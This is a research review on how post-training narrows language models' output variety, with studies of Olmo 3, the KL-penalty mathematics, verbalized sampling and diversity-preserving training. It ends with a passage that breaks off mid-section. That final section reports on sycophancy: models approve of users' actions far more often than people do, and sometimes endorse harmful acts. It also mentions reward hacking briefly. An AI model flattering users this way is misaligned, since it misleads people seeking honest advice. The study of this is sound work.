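Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of the published versions of Olmo 3, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summarising news, solving mathematics problems, writing code and stories, and answering questions on contested topics. Each version answered each prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The team embedded the 16 answers and averaged the distance between every pair, measured as one minus their similarity. The average would be 0 if all the answers meant the same thing.

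The versions form three lines from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through SFT, then preference training with DPO, then RLVR. In the RL-Zero line, the developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points averaged over the 15 tasks.

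| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The average distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. Temperature does not explain this drop. Lowering the base model's temperature from 1, the value Olmo's developers recommend, to 0.6 reduced its variety by only 11%.

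The models lost variety in meaning but not in wording. When the Think model wrote stories, a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model preferred its stories to the base model's 97% of the time, so a reader who saw only one story would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive because this training also changed the model much less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% at the first attempt and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning can still narrow answers considerably. In the Instruct line, it removed 37 points of variety on GSM8K, where the reward favoured one dominant way of solving each problem.

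### Training data from two teachers

Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote all of the roughly 2.3 million worked answers in the Think line's SFT data. SFT uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, so a model that learns well will reproduce the spread of its examples. If the two models that wrote the examples answer in similar ways, the model trained on them will give similar answers too. The Instruct line's examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

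However, the developers started the Instruct line from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. Variety had already fallen to 38% of the base model's level by then, and the second round of SFT raised it to 62%. This is good evidence that SFT does not always reduce a model's variety, and it agrees with what Skobelev and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on people's survey answers.

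The study is weaker evidence about the number of teachers, because the two lines also differ in their prompts, in whether the examples contain reasoning, and in their starting points. Karouzos and colleagues sensibly advise developers who value variety not to rely on one or two teachers, but they didn't vary the number of teachers while keeping everything else the same.

The starting points also help explain why the two lines lost different amounts of variety in DPO. The Think line had little left to lose by that stage, while the Instruct line had more and lost 23 points. Both ended at nearly the same level, so the data seems to have affected when the variety was lost more than how much was lost in total.

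### Hiding the reasoning

A Think model might give similar answers because its reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, the team inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, which made the model answer without reasoning first. They had already excluded the reasoning text from all their measurements, so they compared only the final answers.

Karouzos and colleagues report that variety did not recover on any task and conclude that the loss is in the model's weights rather than in the format of its replies. Their figures support this for 12 of the 15 tasks. The largest gain among these was 0.046, for stories, and variety fell further on several tasks.

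The three summarising tasks are an exception that the paper's conclusion does not mention. On TL;DR, which uses Reddit posts, the distance between summaries doubled without reasoning, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got worse. The judge preferred the model's news summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning, but only 50% of the time without it. Some of the regained variety may therefore consist of mistakes.

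### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

A base model's answers can vary because it makes different mistakes, and that variety isn't worth keeping. The researchers therefore measured variety in two ways on six tasks with checkable answers, among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If the loss came only from removing mistakes, variety among the correct answers would stay the same.

The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on four of these tasks. On GSM8K, the distance fell by 0.094 among all answers and by 0.061 among correct ones, so about 65% of the loss remains when wrong answers are excluded.

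| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

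The paper's text gives a remaining share of 38% for MBPP, which does not match the distances it reports. With either figure, the result depends on the task. On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among failed programs, while on IFEval the model lost variety among correct responses.

The two columns of correct answers do not cover the same problems, which weakens the comparison. The method can only use problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 attempts, and the base model solved far fewer programming problems than the Instruct model did, probably the easier ones.

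No such check exists for stories or contested questions, which have no wrong answers to remove. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety, but its answers contradicted each other almost as much as the base model's did. A separate measure of contradiction fell only from 1.09 to 1.04, where anything above 1 means more contradiction than agreement. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing a range of views or was just inconsistent.

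### Metaphors that a base model already favours

Fortier and colleagues first gave the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used to Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two model families with published training stages. Answers were already very similar after SFT. For the smaller Olmo model, the average similarity was 0.79 after SFT, 0.82 after DPO and 0.83 at the end of training. Nearly the same set of requests produced the most repetitive answers at the end as after SFT.

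These figures start at SFT, so they cannot show whether SFT created the sameness or whether it was already there. To find out, the team ran a small version of SFT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. They used 950 general examples of good answers and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the metaphors used the topics or images that the team planned to study, so they taught the model what a metaphor should look like without teaching it which one to choose.

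The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each of five topics. Its most common image was a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Only its metaphors for hope were fairly mixed. On average, the most common image made up 39% of the metaphors on a topic.

Next, the researchers added a single metaphor for each topic and trained the model again from the start. The effect depended on how much the model already liked the image:

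- When the added metaphor used the favourite image, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%.
- When it used the sixth most common image, that image made up only 1% to 12% of the answers.
- When it used food, the model ignored it. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

The team also repeated a single metaphor for time in the training data. One copy was enough to strengthen a metaphor the model favoured, but the sandwich metaphor needed five to seven copies to take hold.

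The researchers conclude that SFT can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their last result suggests a weaker conclusion, because seven copies are less than 1% of about 1,000 examples. Post-training sets contain millions of examples, and a phrase could easily occur in thousands of them, as the pairing of Elias with a lighthouse did in one open model's data. SFT can evidently introduce a new repeated pattern, but this takes more data than amplifying an existing one.

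The 30 format examples may not have been neutral either. Claude wrote them, so they could have passed on an assistant's taste in metaphors even though they contained none of the images being tested.

### Prompting a base model like an assistant

A more direct test is to look for the same favourites in base models without any fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues had the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 complete metaphors on the five topics. With a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), the completions were varied, and the images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. The team then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words. With this addition, 87% of Llama's completions compared time to a river, while 85% of Olmo's and 76% of Qwen's compared it to a thief.

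Giving three example metaphors instead also narrowed the completions, but how much depended on the examples. After three well-known metaphors, Llama chose a river or a thief 99% of the time. After three less conventional ones, it did so only 29% of the time and used 26 other images.

The base model can therefore be as repetitive as an assistant, depending on the prompt, as the simulator account predicts. A page that opens with three clichés will probably continue with a fourth, so a model that predicts another cliché, such as a river, is predicting the text well. The study includes no human answers, so we cannot tell whether people who had just read the same three clichés would have been more original.

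Finding a preference in a base model also doesn't prove that it came from human writing, because the web already contained a lot of chatbot text when companies trained these models. The researchers suggest that such text may have affected Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others to become repetitive. If they are right, some behaviour that seems to come from pretraining comes from the post-training of earlier models.

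### Random numbers, games and poems

Random numbers provide a clearer case of a small preference that grew in post-training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions of each. Each model picked a whole number from 0 to 10, 1,500 times. The base models' choices were fairly even, with a slight preference for 7. The post-trained models preferred 7 much more strongly, and their choices were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread. The version with Meta's own post-training picked 7 most of the time.

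Variety also fell in a game of hide-and-seek, where it was useful. The model chose a hiding place, and an opponent that knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A player that hid at random would win about 86% of the rounds. The larger base model won 75.5%. After SFT it won 53.1%, after DPO 34.9%, and after the full Tülu recipe, which adds reinforcement learning, 33.2%. SFT and DPO therefore caused similar losses here, unlike in the Think line of Olmo 3.

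In a small poetry contest, human judges rated a base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. The judges' overall preferences correlated more with pleasantness (0.34) than with originality (−0.08). This matters because models learn from such judgements in preference training.

West and Potts compared the models with a perfect random process rather than with people. People also prefer 7, and they avoid repeating a number when they try to write a random sequence. The post-trained models avoided repeats too, while the base models repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance. Post-trained models may therefore choose numbers more like a typical person than their base models do.

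### How far the two studies disagree

The distances and similarities in the two main studies are not directly comparable because the studies used different embedding models, prompts and sampling temperatures (0.6 for Karouzos and colleagues, 1 for Fortier and colleagues). Only Karouzos and colleagues measured the base model on the same tasks as the models trained from it.

However, both studies find that most of the narrowing on open-ended requests is in place after SFT. Both tested the smaller Olmo model in its Instruct line, and they appear to differ over DPO, which removed 23 points of variety in the Olmo study and made little difference in the other. Most of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. In the Olmo study, DPO removed more than 40 points on six tasks, including summarising news, predicting a program's output and harder mathematics. It removed between 2 and 15 points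 on the four sets of open-ended requests, which most resemble the 100 requests in the other study.

The findings on base models are compatible too. Karouzos and colleagues found varied answers with ordinary prompts, as Fortier and colleagues did with their plain opening. The narrow distribution appeared when the prompt resembled an assistant's reply. These results suggest that base models can write in many registers, some of them repetitive, and that post-training makes a repetitive one the default.

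Researchers still disagree about why one particular answer becomes the most common. The river and the number 7 suggest that post-training often strengthens an existing favourite. But Fortier and colleagues also found that the favourite image sometimes changed between the Llama base model, their own fine-tuned version and Meta's assistant. Pretraining seems to supply several candidates, and the later data affects which becomes the most common. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would need to fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts, with answers from few or many sources, at a realistic scale, which neither study did.

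The evidence partly supports the "average of its text" account, since common images are already more likely than others before post-training. It does not support the stronger claim that a base model can produce only those images.

### Steering a post-trained model with examples

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily move the model away from it, for instance by showing it examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks in which a model has to adjust to information in the prompt, such as predicting a person's answer to a survey question from some of their other answers. They compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven.

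After post-training, the models were worse at using examples to revise what they expected from a particular person, but they could still use examples to work out what a task was. On eight ordinary tests of ability, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in only two.

Most of the damage was overconfidence. On the World Values Survey, post-training lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its average penalty from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to 2%, because it gave almost no probability to answers other than its top choice.

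The researchers then trained the base models on long lists of answers, each from a single person or source, using the usual log loss. On new tasks with fixed answer options, the trained models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons, and usually about the same accuracy. Post-training therefore does not have to make a model harder to steer.

### Steering by instruction

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested explicit instructions instead of examples. The study used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each answer represents one side of a cultural difference, in this case how comfortable people are with uncertainty. The researchers trained models to always choose one side, then told them to answer according to one side or the other.

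Before this training, Llama 3.1 followed both instructions on 88% of new questions. Afterwards it did so on 0.9%, and chose the side it had learned, regardless of the instruction. Its success rate at recognising which answer belonged to which side also fell, from 76% to 11%.

The views had not disappeared, however. When the model answered in its own words, it still tended to argue for the other side if told to, though its average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale where 7 is full agreement with the instruction and 4 is neutral. After further training only in recognising which answer matched which side, it again followed both instructions on 95% of questions, while still choosing its trained side by default on 90%. The recognition questions were worded much like the instructions, so recovery may be harder in general than this result suggests.

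This training was deliberately extreme, and companies' post-training mixes many aims. But a little disagreement in the data did not prevent the loss of variety. When the team reversed a quarter of the preferences in a version that used RLHF, the model still chose the majority side on 93% of questions at the strongest setting. With 45% reversed, it chose the majority side on 70%.

### Repeated training on model output

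In these steering experiments, the models could still produce the missing answers, but repeated training on model output can remove rare answers altogether. Fortier and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, for the finding that models trained this way gradually lose the tails of their original distribution.

Sampling alone can remove rare answers when one model is trained on another's output, just as it can leave them out of the original training text. If a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and a second model is trained on only 100 of its answers, there is a 37% chance that the second model's training data doesn't include the rare answer. A third model trained on the second one's output could not recover it. Common answers are rarely lost this way, so the variety lost is mostly in the tail.

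Keeping human data in the training data interrupts the process. If every new model learned from 100 model answers and the same 100 human answers, one of which was the rare one, that answer would always make up at least one in 200 of the examples, half its share among the human answers. On average, its share would stay near 1%. Training on answers from teacher models, as in the Think line, is one round of the same process. Whether a rare answer survives it depends on whether any teacher gave that answer or the developers kept human examples that contain it.

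## Why training on human ratings favours typical answers

When one model learns from another's output, rare answers can disappear by chance. Preference training narrows answers more systematically. Its objective favours a few answers, so even perfect training on unlimited data would reduce variety. Raters may also prefer familiar text, which would make a model's most common answers even more common.

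### The reward and the penalty

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score consistent with those choices, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If high scores were the only goal, the ideal model would give the single highest-scoring answer every time, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. This holds even if the scores capture people's preferences perfectly.

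Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the trained model's distribution of answers to a prompt, and π_ref is the starting distribution, usually that of the model after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one, and β sets how strong the penalty for that distance is. The penalty is meant to preserve what the starting model does well, such as writing coherent sentences. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, adds that it guards against reward hacking, where a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward.

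The distribution that best meets this goal is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Rearranging the terms shows that the goal equals β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on the trained model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the goal is highest when π and π* are identical. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to copying a target distribution, and the target determines how much variety a perfectly trained model would have. DPO skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum.

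### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Reward models usually assume that the odds of preferring A are exp(r(A) − r(B)) (the Bradley–Terry model). Here the odds are 60/40 = 1.5, so the fitted difference in reward is ln(1.5), about 0.405. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/0.1), which is about 58. If both answers were equally likely before training, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

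In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that, in general, the optimal probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. Setting β = 0.1 raises p to the tenth power, which equals the chance that ten randomly chosen raters all prefer the answer. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, ten raters would all choose A about 0.6% of the time and all choose B about 0.01% of the time, a ratio of about 58.

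The table shows how often the optimal model gives answer A if both answers start out equally likely.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' shares. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. If a model starts with no preference among the four policies, training it to the optimum at β = 0.1 makes it recommend a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

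Raters can also split by chance when they have no preference. If they do not care which of two synonyms an answer uses, a 55 to 45 split is enough to make the model choose the majority's word 88% of the time. Slocum and colleagues think this could help explain why words that ChatGPT favours have become far more common in academic papers. Amplifying the majority can be useful when the minority votes are mistakes, because it works like a majority verdict. In the dataset Slocum and colleagues used for their main experiment, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably noise.

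The answer most raters prefer can remain the less likely one if its starting probability is low. If A starts at 1% and B at 99%, the same 60% majority raises A to only 37% when β = 0.1. When β = 0.05, A rises to 97%.

These figures describe an ideal endpoint, but training often stops well short of it, as preference training did in Olmo 3. The shares also measure which answer people prefer to read, not which they would give themselves. A poem that hardly anyone would write can win most comparisons, so preference training can shift a model's usual answer away from people's usual answer, as well as narrowing the range of answers it gives.

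### Reversing the penalty

The KL divergence gives different values depending on which distribution comes first. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, so dropping an answer adds little to the penalty. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers and becomes infinite if the trained model drops any of them, so researchers have often expected it to preserve variety.

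*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the KL penalty matters less than its strength (β), the differences in reward and the starting probabilities. For two answers that start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the paper's formulas with β = 0.1 give a split of 73 to 27 under reverse KL and 71 to 29 under forward KL. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, reverse KL makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Forward KL gives a far less extreme split of 99.5 to 0.5, but this still has a single peak.

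When correct answers get exactly the same reward, as they usually do in RLVR, neither penalty changes how likely they are relative to each other. If one starts out 15 times as likely as another, it remains so whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, because they want every good answer to have a high probability. But if people also give the first answer 15 times as often as the second, the model is no less varied than people in choosing between them.

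Their experiment produced a larger loss of variety than this formula predicts. They trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the training process itself must have added to the collapse.

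Two other papers offer possible explanations. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to maximising average reward, rather than to too little exploration or too weak a penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β causes collapse when a model cannot represent the target distribution exactly. In a hypothetical case, training can reach only two models. One is varied and correct 99% of the time, with a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model. The other is repetitive and always correct, with a divergence of 5. The varied model scores higher on the combined goal (reward minus β times divergence) at β = 0.01, by 0.98 to 0.95, but the repetitive one scores higher at β = 0.001, by 0.995 to 0.989.

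### Raters' preference for familiar text

None of this requires raters to have any particular taste. But in *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters have a typicality bias: when two answers are equally good, people tend to prefer the more familiar one. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have seen them before, and judge text that is easy to process as more truthful.

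To measure the bias, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured each answer's familiarity by the average log probability per token that a base model gave it, and tested whether familiarity predicted which answer raters found more helpful.

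An answer's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when it went from one standard deviation less familiar than its rival to one standard deviation more familiar, with either Llama 3.1 or GLM 4.5 as the base model. The estimated weight of familiarity in the reward, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

If the reward contains α × ln π_ref(y), substituting it into the optimum gives

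π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

where r_true is the part of the reward that reflects real quality. Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training simply raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than one. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3. Three answers that start at 50%, 30% and 20% end at about 78%, 17% and 5%. If people split 50/30/20, the collision ratio would rise from 1 to about 1.7. This fits the earlier finding that post-training often strengthens images that a base model already favours, such as time as a river.

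The evidence is stronger for the direction of this effect than for its size. The estimate of α uses the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For 200-token answers, the equivalent α is 0.57 ÷ 200, or about 0.003. At β = 0.1, the power is then 1.03 instead of 6.7. An answer that was a million times as likely as another would become only about 1.5 million times as likely.

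Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. If one is clumsy or garbled, a human rater has good reason to score it lower, and a base model would reasonably give it a lower probability. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a preference for clear writing.

In a second test, the team used four datasets to measure how often five base models gave a higher probability to the answer that raters had preferred. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance would be 50%. They were lowest, at 51.6% to 56.4%, for human-rated summaries of Reddit posts. In a dataset rated by GPT-4, they were 57.5% to 60.2%. GPT-4 therefore also preferred likely text, so replacing human raters with a model would not necessarily remove this preference.

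### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The same researchers propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The idea is that a collapsed model has one most likely reply to each kind of request. When asked for one joke, it gives its most likely joke, but when asked for a set, even its most likely reply must contain several. Verbalized sampling also made character names in fiction less repetitive.

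The team tested about ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on poems, stories and jokes. Each method produced 30 answers per prompt. The table gives averages across models. Variety is one minus the average embedding similarity, shown as a percentage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the quality of the answers.

| Request | Poems, variety | Poems, quality | Stories, variety | Stories, quality | Jokes, variety | Jokes, quality |
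|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.2 | 59.3 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 | 58.8 | 82.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 82.8 |
| The same, after reasoning | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 83.0 |

Asking for probabilities made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. Quality fell by less than three points on average, but the drop varied between models. The score for Llama 3.1 70B's poems fell from 48.7 to 41.5, while the score for those of OpenAI's o3 stayed at 77.0. On a separate test of factual questions, accuracy did not fall.

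Asking for a list of five answers, without probabilities, produced between 59% and 89% of the gain, depending on the task. When people judged how different the answers were, the list alone produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories.

A later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found even less benefit from the probabilities. It compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that told a model to generate all the answers it could, on questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple prompt covered 92.8% of the correct ones and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. These two models are older or smaller than many in the original study, which found that more capable models benefited more. Still, the safest conclusion is that lists help, and that how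 much the probabilities add depends on the task and the wording.

Only one of the original experiments tested models against real people's behaviour. Models played a person deciding whether to donate up to $2 to a children's charity after a conversation with a persuader. The researchers compared the donations with those from 200 real conversations, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Verbalized sampling reduced this distance from 0.39 to 0.20 on average, while a small Llama model fine-tuned on people's replies reached 0.12. But as with digital twins, predictions for individuals improved little, with the average error per conversation falling only from 0.65 to 0.63.

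### Hidden answers and erased answers

Training cannot have erased all of a model's varied answers if a different request brings them back. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way to widen the range of answers without retraining, by varying the language in which a model reasons.

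Under this theory, we should also expect training to make some answers very rare without removing them. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is never zero, so every answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. When 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and β = 0.1, the other has a probability of about one in a million, so users would almost never see it. The same answer may be common for a different request, because each request has its own distribution.

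Lists are better evidence that models can produce moderately uncommon answers than that they can produce very rare ones. In one test, models answered 40 questions that each had at least 20 correct answers, such as naming a US state. Over 100 answers per question, the models gave 10% of the correct answers when asked for one at a time, 64% when asked for lists of 20, and 67% when asked for lists with probabilities. About a third were still missing, although the models surely knew most of those.

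Claude 4 Sonnet's results for US states suggest how this happens. When asked for one state at a time, it named California 95 times out of 100 and only two different states in total. With verbalized sampling, it named California five times and covered 20 states. The model apparently gave the same 20 states in every list, since five such lists would produce exactly these numbers.

Variety within a list also does not show that the model has recovered its original distribution. A request for five different jokes forces the model to include some it would otherwise rarely produce, whether or not people tell them often. The researchers' proof that stated probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution assumes that the model states them accurately.

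### Training methods that keep more variety

Changing the prompt does not remove the cause, so researchers have also tried changing the training objective. The KL penalty in standard training combines two terms, both with weight β. One discourages answers that are unlikely under the starting model, and the other rewards the trained model for giving varied answers. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the variety term a separate, larger weight.

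In the example where 60% of raters prefer A and both answers start equally likely, raising that weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers A's share from 98% to 88%. At a weight of 1, A's share is 60%, the same as among the raters. Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution of whole answers, so the preferred answers stay the most likely, whereas raising the temperature flattens the distribution for each token separately.

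The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B to compare Soft Preference Learning with DPO on nine pairings of a variety measure and a quality measure. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine, and on six it also beat methods that cut off unlikely tokens. On the hardest school mathematics problems, it solved 10% more than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, but DPO did better on easy and medium problems.

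The method's output got worse when the weight on variety was high, and it worked best at weights far too low to reproduce the split among raters. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the ratings may be one reason. Judging from the formula, another may be that a large weight on variety also weakens the influence of the starting model, which supplies much of the fluency.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), finds the good answer that is most likely under the starting model and gives each less likely good answer a bonus of β times the difference in log probability between the two. If one correct answer starts out 15 times as likely as another and β = 0.1, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 15, or 0.27. At the optimum, this exactly cancels the initial difference, and both answers become equally likely.

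With MARA, many runs of the task with 1 and 2 produced both numbers about equally often. The results on creative questions were less clear. The starting model gave an average of 4.01 distinct answers, and a standard training method reduced this to 3.88. MARA reached 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward KL gain is large compared with the error. On an embedding measure of variety, MARA did no better than standard training and remained below the starting model. It scored higher on a reward model not used in training, so the extra distinct answers did not reduce measured quality.

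Song's survey lists further approaches, such as DivPO, which favours good but rare answers when selecting training examples. These methods aim at different distributions. Soft Preference Learning can approach the proportions in which raters prefer different answers, while MARA spreads probability evenly over all answers above a quality threshold. Neither would necessarily match how often people give each answer. If 70% of people would name their horse Star, a model trained with MARA to treat all good names equally would give more varied names than people do, so it would not match their behaviour.

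## Sycophancy measured against human advice

Sycophancy means agreeing with or affirming a user more than the facts or the situation warrant. Training on ratings probably produces it, since people who ask for advice may give higher marks to an answer that takes their side. The three accounts also predict different rates of approval. A model that copied the average person would approve of users' actions about as often as people do. A model that simulated many speakers would approve more or less often depending on which speaker the prompt evoked. A model that reflected its rewards could approve far more often than people do, if raters liked approval.

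### Eleven models and three kinds of request

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven post-trained models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, on three sets of text:

- 3,027 questions asking for personal advice, each paired with one human reply;
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all with a verdict against the person who posted;
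- 6,560 sentences from another advice forum in which people mention harmful things they have done or might do, such as lying about documents or forging a signature.

For the first and third sets, GPT-4o labelled each reply as explicitly approving of the user's action, explicitly disapproving, or neither. The endorsement rate is the number of approving replies divided by the number that either approved or disapproved. For the Reddit posts, the models had to choose between "at fault" and "not at fault".

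| Requests | Models' average rate | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 87% | 39% | 48 percentage points |
| Reddit posts with a verdict against the author | 51% | 0%, by construction | 51 percentage points |
| Statements of harmful acts | 47% | none | cannot be calculated |

The published article describes the first difference as "48% higher", meaning 48 percentage points. The models were at 87%, more than twice the human rate, whereas a relative increase of 48% would have put them at 58%. The article's main finding, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is also in percentage points. According to Stanford University (2026), this figure combines the general advice and the Reddit posts, so it excludes the harmful statements, for which the researchers had no human replies.

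A Reddit user left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply said visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the user was not at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

However, a model that chose its verdicts by tossing a coin would clear 50% of these authors, so 51% could reflect either poor judgement or a bias towards the user. To tell these apart, we would also need to know how often the models blame people whom Reddit cleared. When the researchers let the models answer freely instead of choosing a verdict, the average rose to 56%.

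### The missing criticism

Most replies to the general questions took no explicit side, and the endorsement rate excludes them. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title as the article, gives the counts for each model, so we can work out what share of all replies approved or disapproved.

| Replies to general advice questions | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
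| Explicitly approve of the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly disapprove | 19% | 3% |
| Neither | 68% | 72% |

The models approved about twice as often as people but disapproved much less often. About one human reply in five told the user that they were doing something wrong, compared with about one model reply in 30. Much of the gap in endorsement rates therefore comes from the models rarely giving criticism that is common among people.

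These shares are less certain than the endorsement rates. Two people sorted a sample of replies into four categories, which separated implicit approval from neutrality, and agreed on only 49% of the replies. When they only had to distinguish explicit approval from explicit disapproval, they agreed on 84%.

The same calculation makes the results on harmful statements look less alarming. GPT-5 took an explicit side in only 8% of its replies and endorsed the harmful act in 57% of those, so it explicitly endorsed the act in about 4% of all replies. The average across models was about 10%. Among replies that took a side, the endorsement rate ranged from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. People might also let a passing remark go without comment, so these data don't show whether the models were more permissive than people.

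### Which people the models are compared with

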